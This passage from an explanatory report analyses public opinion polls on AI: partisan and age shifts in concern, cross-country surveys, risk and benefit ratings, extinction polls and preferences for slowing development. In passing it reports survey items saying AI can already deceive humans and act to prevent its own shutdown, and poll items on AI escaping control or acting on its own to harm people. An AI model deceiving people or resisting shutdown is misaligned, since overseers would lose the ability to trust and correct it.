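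Heavy AI use does not seem to explain why young people are more pessimistic. In Annenberg's summer wave, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users, who were evenly divided between positive and negative views. Using AI may make people like it more, or people who dislike it may avoid it.

Republicans used to be more concerned about AI than Democrats, but Democrats are now more concerned. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that in 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited. By June 2025 the gap had closed, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A year later, the figures were 49% of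 Republicans and 56% of Democrats. Since the national total was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, Republicans must have become less concerned as Democrats became more so. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that this worry rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but stayed at about 45% among conservatives.

The party gap looks larger when there is no middle answer. Democrats were 7 points more negative than Republicans on Pew's question and 5 points more negative on Annenberg's, both of which offered a middle answer. The gap was 16 points in the October Ipsos poll, which did not offer one, with 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans saying AI is bad for society. Evidently, many people in both parties say "equal" when they can but lean in different directions when they can't.

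One explanation for the switch is the change of president. Republicans were more worried under Joe Biden, and Democrats became more worried after Donald Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", returned to office in January 2025. People may be less alarmed by a powerful technology when their own party is in charge of it. Trust in regulation shifted in the same way. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February 2026 that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. But the presidency has changed only once since Pew began asking, so other events of those years could be responsible. Young adults also lean Democratic, so the changes by age and by party may partly be the same change.

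So far neither party has gained much from AI as an issue. When ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked half of the October sample which party they trusted more to handle AI, 26% chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither.

### Other countries

In 2025, Pew asked its question in 24 other countries and found less concern about AI in many of them than in the United States (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*).

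The broadest comparison over time comes from the polling company Ipsos, whose results appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of data on AI. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. It found that 59% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% in 2024 and 52% in 2022. But 52% agreed that such products make them nervous, up from 50% in 2024. Nervousness had been only 39% in 2022 and jumped to 52% in 2023, at about the same time as concern jumped in Pew's American series. (The list of countries has changed over the years, so small movements may not mean much.)

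In the Ipsos surveys, nervousness and favourable verdicts both became more common, whereas in the United States concern grew while excitement shrank. The model in the previous section would predict this joint rise if people had come to think AI more powerful, although the extra nervousness and the extra optimism could belong to different people. The two shares for 2025 add up to 111%, so at least 11% of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

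Views also differ widely between countries. In China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80% expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and China and Indonesia had the highest levels of excitement. North Americans and Europeans were generally more nervous and less excited, but between 2022 and 2025, agreement that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points in one year, while excitement rose by 2.

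Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which covered 32 countries in 2026, found that Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. People in the United States, Canada, Australia and Great Britain were more nervous and less excited about AI than people in most other countries. Still, a majority of Americans called AI's impact on society today "mixed", while 35% called it negative and 10% positive.

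Australians have become much more pessimistic about AI. The Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, asks them whether AI's potential benefits to society outweigh its risks, or the reverse. In its *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), the share who thought the benefits were greater fell from 45% in 2024 to 34% in 2026, while the share who thought the risks were greater rose from 52% to 64%. Opinion moved in the same direction across age groups, education levels and incomes. In the United States, by contrast, concern has risen since 2023 among adults under 30 but fallen among those aged 50 to 64.

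### Why countries differ

Ipsos attributes American pessimism about AI to distrust. Many Americans believe the economy is rigged for the rich and powerful, so they expect other people to get the gains from AI. Figures on regulation fit this account. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed and well below the average of 54%, according to Stanford HAI. The share was 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia, where people are also far more optimistic about AI. But Americans distrusted their institutions well before 2022, so distrust alone can't explain the sudden rise in concern between 2022 and 2023. It may have started to affect opinions about AI only once people were paying attention to the technology.

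*Conditional Values* suggests that distrust of institutions could either reduce or increase support for AI. People who trust their institutions may welcome AI because they expect those institutions to manage it well. But where officials are corrupt or biased, people may welcome AI as a cleaner replacement for them. *Conditional Values* cites an experiment on content moderation, which found that distrust of other people can increase trust in AI. If both effects are real, we can infer little about a country's view of AI from its level of trust unless we also know what people there think AI will be used for.

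Another explanation is that people's views of AI follow from their views of science. *Conditional Values* tests this with data from the World Values Survey, an international academic survey that asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Its 40,960 respondents came from 24 countries, including Bangladesh, Egypt, Japan, Nigeria, Peru, Sweden and the United States, and fieldwork began in 2024 or 2025 depending on the country. Of these respondents, 4,730 said they had never heard of AI. Among the 33,803 who gave a verdict, 57% (unweighted) said AI was good for humanity. A machine-learning model then predicted each person's verdict from their other answers. The best predictor was whether they thought science and technology make the world better or worse, and this was also among the leading predictors in every country when each was analysed separately.

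People could have loved vaccines and hated AI, even though both are products of science and technology, but for the most part they didn't. They may be relying on the affect heuristic, applying a general feeling about technology to AI without considering what is distinctive about it, such as surveillance or machines that make decisions by themselves.

But a trait that separates optimists from pessimists within a country doesn't necessarily explain why one country is more optimistic than another. When *Conditional Values* grouped the 24 countries by their people's values, the religious and traditional group had the most favourable average view of AI, though it wasn't especially optimistic about science. People in those countries may like AI because they see it as a source of national strength or economic catch-up. Values in general were a poor guide to individual opinion. The analysis sorted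 respondents into 11 types by their values and social position, and the share who thought AI was good for humanity varied only from 49% to 62% from type to type.

People's views of AI may also depend on what they expect to gain from it. Ipsos found that 49% of American workers said AI had saved them time at work, against an average of 62% across the 32 countries. In 2025, Americans were also less likely than average to think AI would improve their own jobs (33% against 40%). This explanation is probably partly right, but people who already like AI are more likely to use it and notice that it helps.

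Finally, some of the differences may come from how the surveys were done. Ipsos does most of its interviewing online, and in poorer countries the people who answer online surveys tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the general population. Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerian sample in another online survey, run by the University of Melbourne, was disproportionately urban and educated. People in some countries may also be more inclined to agree with any statement, which would raise both the share who see more benefits than drawbacks and the share who feel nervous. That wouldn't easily explain the results in China and Indonesia, though, where excitement was very high but fewer than half of respondents were nervous.

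### What a verdict leaves out

None of these polls can show how many people hold the double-edged view, or whether that number is growing. Suppose that in 2021 one person rated AI's potential good and potential harm at 8 out of 10 each, and another rated both at 5. Both would have told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited. By 2026 the first has raised harm to 10, and the second has lowered good to 2. Both now say they are more concerned than excited. Pew's trend records the same change for each, but the first person expects AI to matter even more than before, while the second now expects little good from it. The double-edged view may have become more common if the long rise in American concern comes mainly from people like the first, or rarer if it comes mainly from people like the second.

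People who expect AI to do more good than harm can also have serious fears about it. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At least 7% of the sample must therefore have given both answers, though anyone looking only at the first question would class them as optimists.

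## Surveys that rate AI's risks and benefits separately

In 2025, 15% of US adults rated both the risks and the benefits of AI for society as high or very high, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Pew asked about risks and benefits in separate questions, and 57% gave the risks one of those ratings, while 25% did so for the benefits. Most surveys publish only the separate totals, but Pew also published the overlap, so its 15% is the most direct estimate so far of how many Americans hold both views. American opinion of AI has worsened on some measures since then.

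### Do people who see more risk see less benefit?

If the two ratings were unrelated, about 14% of people would have rated both high (57% of 25%). The actual figure was 15%. Of the people who saw high benefits, 60% also saw high risks (15 out of 25), compared with 56% of everyone else (42 out of 75). The first percentage would have been much lower than the second if people had judged both risks and benefits by a single feeling about AI, and much higher if they had judged both by AI's power. In the power-and-liking model, a correlation this close to zero means that Americans disagree about as much over how powerful AI is as over whether they like it.

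The calculation above could miss a weak inverse relationship, because it counts people who answered "not sure" as not seeing high risks or high benefits, when they gave no rating. On risks, 11% were not sure, and on benefits, 15%. If everyone who was unsure about the risks was also unsure about the benefits, 85% of the sample rated both. Among them, 60% of those who saw high benefits also saw high risks, compared with between 63% and 70% of the rest. On that assumption, people who saw high benefits were slightly less likely to see high risks, as the affect heuristic predicts.

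Few Americans in Pew's results hold the double-edged view that AI has both high risks and high benefits, mainly because only 25% expect high benefits. Most of that 25% already see high risks, so persuading the rest of them that the risks are high would add at most 10 points to the overlap. Only about a quarter of those who see high risks also see high benefits, so convincing the others of AI's benefits, without reassuring them about its risks, could make the double-edged view much more common.

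A looser definition gives much larger numbers. In Pew's survey, 83% rated the risks as at least medium and 66% rated the benefits as at least medium, so at least 49% must have done both. Many of these people probably expect a moderate amount of good and harm, which isn't the double-edged view. IT Brief Australia reports that 83% of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries believed AI can offer a wide range of benefits, but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 37% believed in the benefits but were unwilling to trust AI. But people can distrust a chatbot because it gets facts wrong, without expecting great harm from it.

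*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports similar totals from a slightly later online survey of 2,519 American adults, conducted in October 2025. On five-point scales, 48.6% chose one of the top two answers for AI's risks to society and 25.5% did so for its benefits. The share who gave both a high rating could be anywhere from zero to 25.5%, and would be about 12% if the ratings were unrelated. When people rated AI's effects on themselves, the shares were nearly equal, at 24.1% for high risks and 25.3% for high benefits.

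Two comparisons in this survey seem to reflect how powerful people think AI is more than how much they like it. People rated generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, lower than AI in general for both risk (40.3%) and benefit (21.7%). The survey's description of AI in general had included medical research and military uses, which probably made it seem more consequential. Adults aged 65 and over were the least likely age group to see high risks (44.1%) and also the least likely to see high benefits (20.0%). Perhaps they expect AI to bring less change, or expect to see less of that change themselves.

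Eom and colleagues also asked people whether they agreed with statements about using AI in science and technology. Of the respondents, 65.9% at least somewhat agreed that it will "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits", and 59.4% that it will cross boundaries that should never be crossed. At least a quarter of the sample must have agreed with both. Agreeing with both seems closer to the double-edged view than a pair of risk and benefit ratings does, though here too some people may tend to agree with any statement.

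*Whose AI?* (Bao, Krause and colleagues, 2022) identified a group with the double-edged view before ChatGPT existed. It sorted a nationally representative sample of 2,700 Americans into five groups by how they rated AI's risks and benefits. The "ambivalent" saw high risks and high benefits, the "ambiguous" saw moderate levels of both, and the "indifferent" saw little of either. A question that asked only for an overall verdict would tend to put all three groups in the middle. The "negative" thought the risks outweighed the benefits, and the "tepid" saw slightly more benefit than risk. No group saw high benefits and low risks, which fits Pew's later finding that most people who expect great benefits are also worried.

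### Accepting reasons on both sides

The Future of Life Institute's survey on expert-level and superhuman AI seems to show that the double-edged view is far more common than 15%. The firm Bryson Gillette ran it between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI, then judged whether each possible benefit on a list was a good or bad reason to develop it, and whether each possible risk on another list was a good or bad reason not to. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), majorities accepted each reason on both lists. Of the respondents, 67% considered solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI and 66% considered the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to, so at least 33% must have accepted both.

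For expert-level AI, which would match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, people were keener on the benefits and about as worried by the risks. 83% agreed that curing diseases was a good reason to develop it, and 64% agreed that the danger of AI systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to, so at least 47% accepted both reasons.

These majorities are compatible with Pew's 15%, because agreeing that something is a good reason to build AI or not is different from rating how large AI's risks or benefits are. Someone may put the chance of extinction at 1% and still think it an excellent reason not to build superhuman AI, or doubt that AI will ever cure cancer and still agree that a cure would be a good reason to try. Respondents also did not have to think of these outcomes themselves, because the survey listed them, after an introduction about the enormous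 benefits supporters expect and the extreme risks critics warn of. Pew gave no such list and asked about AI in general, which for many people means chatbots.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, so readers may suspect that it worded the questions to produce alarm. Such wording could have raised agreement with the risks, but it hardly explains the majorities for the benefits. The awkward form of the risk questions may be a bigger problem. Between 22% and 24% of respondents called each of the six risks of superhuman AI a *bad* reason not to develop the technology. Some of them presumably thought the danger unlikely, but it's strange that the share was nearly the same for human extinction as for a transformation of society and its values. Some people probably ticked "bad" because they thought extinction would be bad, in which case the survey understates how many took the risks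 seriously.

The survey also included 16 questions about what AI can already do. People who knew more accepted more reasons on both sides, but the difference was much larger for risks. The table gives some of the results for superhuman AI, showing the share of people who called each benefit a good reason to develop it and each risk a good reason not to.

| Item | 12–16 correct | 8–11 correct | 0–7 correct |
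|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit: solving all major scientific challenges | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| Benefit: creating abundance and eliminating scarcity | 71% | 67% | 54% |
| Benefit: ending disease, ageing and death | 55% | 60% | 55% |
| Risk: AI becoming impossible to control | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Risk: concentration of power in whoever creates it | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| Risk: potential extinction of humanity | 79% | 65% | 48% |

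Across both kinds of AI, the best-informed group was more likely than the worst-informed to accept each of the 12 risks and 11 of the 13 benefits. For superhuman AI, the gap between these groups averaged 25 points for the risks and 8 for the benefits. This agrees with the wider literature. Dreksler and colleagues found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can also be more concerned about particular risks.

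The quiz results can't establish that learning about AI leads people to the double-edged view. The quiz counted people as correct if they said that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, so people already inclined to think AI dangerous had an advantage. Respondents who clicked at random would have scored badly and also accepted fewer reasons on both lists, which would produce some of the same pattern. People who described themselves as experts, or who used AI often, had views closer to those of the low scorers.

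### Seventy-one scenarios in Germany

The most detailed separate ratings come from Germany, where Brauner and colleagues surveyed 1,100 members of the public. They also surveyed 119 academic AI experts, 77 of them from Germany. Each person rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71, such as AI driving cars, running companies or destroying humanity within ten years. They judged how likely each scenario was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall. The six-point scales had no middle answer. The results below use a scale from −100 to +100, where 0 is neutral.

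| Measure | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | +12.7 | +25.2 |
| Average risk | +34.7 | +19.3 |
| Average benefit | −5.2 | +15.3 |
| Average overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |
| Correlation of risk and benefit across people | −0.64 | −0.30 |
| Weight of risk in overall value | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| Weight of benefit in overall value | +0.70 | +0.62 |

The correlation of −0.64 is across people. Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over their 15 scenarios and found that people with high averages for risk mostly had low averages for benefit. In the power-and-liking model, this would mean that the German public's liking for AI varied about four and a half times as much as its sense of AI's power.

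*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) averaged everyone's ratings of each scenario and found that the riskier scenarios also seemed less useful, with a correlation of −0.52. This correlation describes differences between scenarios rather than between people. If everybody agreed that AI surveillance is risky and useless and that AI medicine is safe and useful, the correlation across scenarios would be strongly negative, but there would be no inverse relationship across people because their ratings would not differ. Only the correlation across people therefore bears on how many hold the double-edged view.

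The correlation across scenarios also depends on which scenarios the researchers chose. "AI improves our health" describes a benefit and "AI is misused by criminals" describes a harm, so people predictably rated the first as useful and the second as risky. People can more easily rate a scenario as both risky and beneficial when it describes only an ability. The public rated AI that learns faster than humans at +34.6 for risk and +21.6 for benefit, AI that can optimise itself at +43.0 and +11.6, and self-driving cars at +36.1 and +22.3.

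Across people, the German ratings of risk and benefit were strongly opposed, while Pew's were almost unrelated. Pew sorted people into "high" and "not high", which loses detail and could explain a little of the difference. If American ratings had been as strongly opposed as the German ones, about 6% of Americans would have rated both high, compared with the actual 15%, according to a rough calculation that assumes both ratings follow bell curves.

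The German survey's design is a likelier explanation. Half of the respondents finished in under ten minutes, though the survey asked for 75 ratings as well as answers about their personality and background. That is less than eight seconds per rating, not much more than the 5.2-second limit that strengthened the inverse relationship in Finucane and colleagues' experiment. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that they captured quick emotional reactions more than careful weighing. Averaging over 15 scenarios also cancels out much of the randomness in people's answers, which makes any underlying relationship easier to see. Pew had only one rating of each kind per person. There may also be a real difference between the two countries.

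### What an overall verdict gives weight to

The last two rows of the table show how much risk and benefit each count towards overall value. They come from a regression, which finds the weights that best predict people's verdicts from their other ratings. For the German public it gives

value = −3.6 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

For the public's average risk rating of 34.7 and average benefit rating of −5.2, the formula gives a value of about −20, which matches the public's actual average. The formula accounts for 82% of the variation in the public's value ratings, and a similar one accounts for 55% of the variation in the experts' ratings.

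Benefit counted about twice as much as risk in the public's overall verdicts on AI, and about three times as much in the experts'. Someone who rated both at +80 would have a predicted verdict of about +24, and someone who rated both at −80 would have one of about −31. The formula makes people who see AI as both risky and beneficial look like mild optimists, and people who expect little from AI look like pessimists. In the simple model, where risk and benefit have equal weight, a person's sense of AI's power does not affect the verdict.

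The weights may exaggerate the importance of benefit, though. One scale ran from "useless" to "useful" and the other from "negative" to "positive", and people may have treated these as nearly the same question. The public's ratings on the two scales had a correlation of 0.87. A regression also can't show whether people formed an overall opinion by weighing risk and benefit, or decided how they felt first and then rated the risk and benefit to match.

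### Experts and the public

The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public, and their two ratings were less opposed, which leaves more room for seeing AI as both risky and useful. Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity makes experts less sensitive to risk. Experts may also have a more detailed picture of AI, so their answers depend less on one overall feeling about it. Or optimists may be more likely to choose a career in AI. The expert sample was also far from random, since Brauner and colleagues invited about 450 researchers through their own contacts and published email addresses, and kept 119.

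American surveys find a similar gap. *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) reports that Pew questioned 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024, and that the experts were more optimistic about nearly every area of life. The gap was widest in areas such as medical care, schools and jobs. 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of experts, according to *A 50-Point Gap* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Respondents gave a single judgment on each area, so their answers can't show whether experts expect more good, less harm or both. The German ratings suggest both, as experts rated risk 15 points lower than the public did and benefit 20 points higher.

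### High risk as a sign of power

In most of Europe's larger countries, people seem to see moderate benefits and somewhat larger risks. *Beyond Killer Robots* reports a nine-country survey that Ipsos ran online in early 2026 with 1,000 people per country. It measured risk and benefit with four statements each, on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. Germans averaged 4.91 for risk and 4.25 for benefit, the French 5.43 and 4.25, and the British 5.39 and 4.37. Converted to the scale from −100 to +100, the German averages are about +30 for risk and +8 for benefit, which is close to the earlier German results even though the questions were completely different.

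Across the nine countries, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, after controlling for how beneficial they thought AI was, how hawkish they were and several other differences. Each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support, and each extra point of perceived benefit with 0.45. *Beyond Killer Robots* had predicted that perceived risk would reduce support. It offers two possible explanations: people who think AI is dangerous may want their own army to have it before a rival does, or they may rate its risk highly as a way of saying that AI is important. In both cases, they think AI is powerful. The result would be hard to explain if risk ratings measured only dislike of AI.

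Another explanation is that some people give high ratings to everything. They would agree with statements about both risk and benefit, and also call military AI appropriate. The survey excluded people who gave suspiciously identical answers, but not those who merely lean towards agreeing.

### How bad and how likely

Another weakness of risk ratings as a measure of the double-edged view is that they don't show which harms people have in mind. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) criticises most studies of AI risk for this, arguing that general ratings are superficial. This matters for Pew's 57%, whose most common reason was that AI will erode human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy. That could be a very large harm if it happened to everyone, but it falls far short of extinction.

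When people rate risks, they also seem to mix how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. The German public gave "AI destroys humanity" a risk rating of +42.3, lower than "AI is misused by criminals" (+68.4) and "AI supervises our private life" (+67.1). Hardly anyone can believe that surveillance would be worse than the end of humanity, so the ratings evidently also reflect likelihood. People thought that criminal misuse was very likely (+67.7) and that AI would probably not destroy humanity (−19.8). Someone who holds the double-edged view but thinks a catastrophe very unlikely might reasonably tell Pew that AI's risks are medium, and would then not be counted in the 15%.

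## Polls about extinction, pace and the long-run future

In September 2026, people who build AI warned the public that it could kill everyone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the leading US AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Elon Musk endorsed the idea, as did Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. President Donald Trump opposed it because he thought China would gain an advantage.

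By the end of the month, at least five polls had asked Americans for their views. Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September for the news site Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

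Quinnipiac University Poll asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In the results, published on 30 September, 38% of respondents were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

Quinnipiac asked people whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks without supervision. 52% chose humans and 33% chose agents. Because respondents had to choose, the share who worry about agents at all could be higher than 33%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports another September poll, which found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

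People who fear that others will misuse AI can easily also see it as double-edged. A terrorist designing a virus and a medical researcher would both need an AI that is highly capable and follows instructions. People who mainly fear that AI will escape control have more reason to doubt its benefits too, since an AI that ignores instructions would be of little use in medical research.

### Did the warnings change opinion?

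Overall opinion of AI hardly changed. In Quinnipiac University polls, 55% of respondents said in March that AI would do more harm than good, and 53% said so in September.

Opinion about the pace of AI doesn't seem to have hardened either. Three polls covered it in 2026, two of them before the warnings. The February figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the May figures from YouGov. The September figures come from a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

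| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May | 71% | 27% | 2% | none reported |
| AP-NORC, late September | 64% | 27% | 8% | none reported |

Excluding those who were not sure, 75% of Pew's respondents said "too fast" in February, compared with 71% in a second pollster's survey in May and about 65% in a third's after the warnings. The pollsters used different wordings and samples, so the decline is weak evidence that Americans had become more relaxed. But the polls show no sign that the warnings persuaded many more people that AI was moving too fast.

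Republicans may have become less worried about the pace of AI development. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. In September the figures were 76% and 54%, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Perhaps some Republicans followed Trump when he came out against a slowdown. But the polls also differ on age. YouGov found more concern about pace among people over 65 than among those under 30, while AP-NORC found more concern among the young. YouGov's respondents sign up for its panel, while NORC recruits its own at random, so the two polls may have reached different kinds of older Republicans.

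One poll did find a rapid change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that by 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks "very serious". This is compatible with Quinnipiac's steady results, because people who already thought AI would do more harm than good had no stronger answer to choose, and a warning about extinction is little evidence of whether AI will be a nuisance in daily life.

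Under the power-and-liking model, the warnings may also have made AI seem more powerful without changing how much people liked it. More people could then have come to see AI as both dangerous and beneficial, while overall opinion stayed the same. But overall opinion would also have stayed the same if most people had ignored the warnings. Telling these explanations apart would require separate ratings of risk and benefit from the same people before and after the warnings.

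### Why concern is not a probability

How concerned people are about a danger depends not only on how likely they think it is, but also on how bad it would be, how soon it might come, and whether worrying seems to have any point. A parent can be very concerned about a 1% chance that a child is seriously ill, while a fatalist can put the chance of AI killing everyone at 20% and not worry. So Quinnipiac's 73% is the share of people who are concerned, not the public's average p(doom) or the share who expect a catastrophe. The question's wording also makes it easier to agree with, since AI could "potentially threaten" human survival without killing anyone.

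Roser takes the result to mean that 73% of Americans "believe there is a risk" that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Taken literally, this seems right, because people who thought there was no risk would have nothing to be concerned about. The figure may even be too low, since some of those who were "not so concerned" presumably think the risk is real but small. Politico's poll asked about risk directly and found a similar result, with 63% seeing at least a moderate risk.

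The 73% is less convincing if "believe there is a risk" means that people had considered the matter and reached that belief. Only about 2% gave Quinnipiac no answer, although some respondents had surely never thought about extinction before the call. Someone in that position can easily say "somewhat concerned", especially when a live interviewer has just suggested that humanity might not survive.

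The answers also look much like those to a vaguer question. In March, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about AI, without naming any danger, and 38% said very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned. For human survival in September, the figures were 38% and 35%. Many people may have been expressing the same general unease both times. (General concern could have risen by September, in which case naming extinction would have made more of a difference than these figures suggest.)

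The 38% who were very concerned are therefore a better guide to how many Americans seriously fear for human survival. In March, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Strong concern, at least, doesn't come mainly from people who have never thought about AI.

Politico's 17% also needs care, because taken literally it means that one American in six has a p(doom) close to those of Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. Random clicking can't explain much of it. If a tenth of the sample had picked at random from, say, six answers, that would have added less than two points. The word "could" probably matters more, since someone might be almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, as nuclear weapons could, without being at all certain that it will. The question also asked about the risk "eventually",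 which leaves a lot of time for things to go wrong. Asking for a percentage would remove only some of this ambiguity, because people's p(doom) depends partly on the answer format.

### What people expect in the long run

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, a majority of Americans believed that somebody would develop superhuman AI, although more people thought technical limits or governments would prevent superhuman AI than expert-level AI. According to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026), one of the few long-running polls on such expectations is YouGov's, which asks twice a year whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Because of the word "ever", a person who expects this in 2030 gives the same answer as one who expects it in 2300.

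Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that 70% of 1,741 registered voters surveyed in February 2026 thought AI would make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. More of them expected the change to be negative than positive. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and 8% said slower.

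People are more pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society than on themselves. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked about AI's impact over the next 20 years. For society, 40% expected a negative impact, 16% a positive one, and 31% equal amounts of both. For themselves, the figures were 31%, 23% and 27%, and 19% were not sure. An AI catastrophe would affect respondents along with everyone else, so if extinction were their main concern, the two sets of answers should be closer together. Most of the pessimists are probably thinking of harms they expect mainly others to suffer, such as losing a job.

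Many people doubt that AI's gains will be widely shared. In May, 64% of Americans told YouGov that AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone. Of this group, 69% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects. Among those who thought such gains were likely, 55% were optimistic. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 51% expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries and 7% expected AI to narrow it.

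These answers make it less clear what counts as a large benefit. Someone may believe that AI will create enormous wealth and that a few companies will keep nearly all of it. That person could reasonably rate AI's benefits for society as high, because the wealth is real, or low, because most people will get little of it. Some people who think AI is extremely powerful may therefore be missing from the 15% of Americans who rated both its risks and its benefits as high.

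Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of 37 countries polled by Gallup, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. People in those countries who feel positive may still fear a catastrophe or want a slower pace, but the American results on those questions don't indicate how many do.

### How fast people want AI to develop

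In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for what US AI companies should do. Slowing down was the most popular, at 47%. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the alternatives offered. In the Future of Life Institute survey, just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. The share was 48% when Politico's poll offered a choice between a pause and continued development, and 30% when people could also choose to slow down. Many people who support a pause evidently want something less drastic, and choose a pause when that option is missing.

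Agreement is highest when a question mentions no trade-off. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels in June, and 82% agreed that no company should create AI that outthinks people before proving that humans can keep it under control. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and people tend to agree with survey statements whatever their content, so questions that pose a trade-off are more informative. Fox News asked one, described in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), and Gallup asked another with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technology and national security.

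| Poll | Cautious answer | Share | Other answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Require independent safety standards, even if this slows AI down | 86% | Oppose this | 9% |
| Gallup | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 9% |
| Balara, December 2025 (voters) | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 20% |
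| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | Pause, because AI is "good enough" | 48% | Keep going, because advanced AI could bring significant benefits | 31% |

The cautious answer leads by much less in the last row, the only one where choosing it means doing without the benefits of more advanced AI. People readily accept delay but are less willing to give up what AI might do for them. The public would answer this way if many people thought both the benefits and the dangers were large.

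People could also want AI to slow down without expecting great benefits or a catastrophe. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in New Mexico, called AI "wonderful for certain applications" and feared that it would make people lazy, yet the speed of development didn't bother her. "Slow down" may also attract people who have no firm opinion, because it is a middle answer.

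### When slowing down is the best choice

Someone who thinks AI could do enormous good and enormous harm might seem to have no clear reason to prefer any particular pace. In fact, a simple calculation often favours slowing down. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe, *B* the value of AI's benefits if all goes well, and *L* the loss if it doesn't. The expected value of developing AI is then

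value = (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

Suppose that *B* is 100 and *L* is 1,000, so a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as success would be good. Racing ahead brings the full benefit at the full risk. Slowing down reduces the benefit by a tenth, because cures and other gains come later, but it halves *p* by giving people time to find and fix problems. Stopping permanently brings neither benefit nor catastrophe, so its value is 0.

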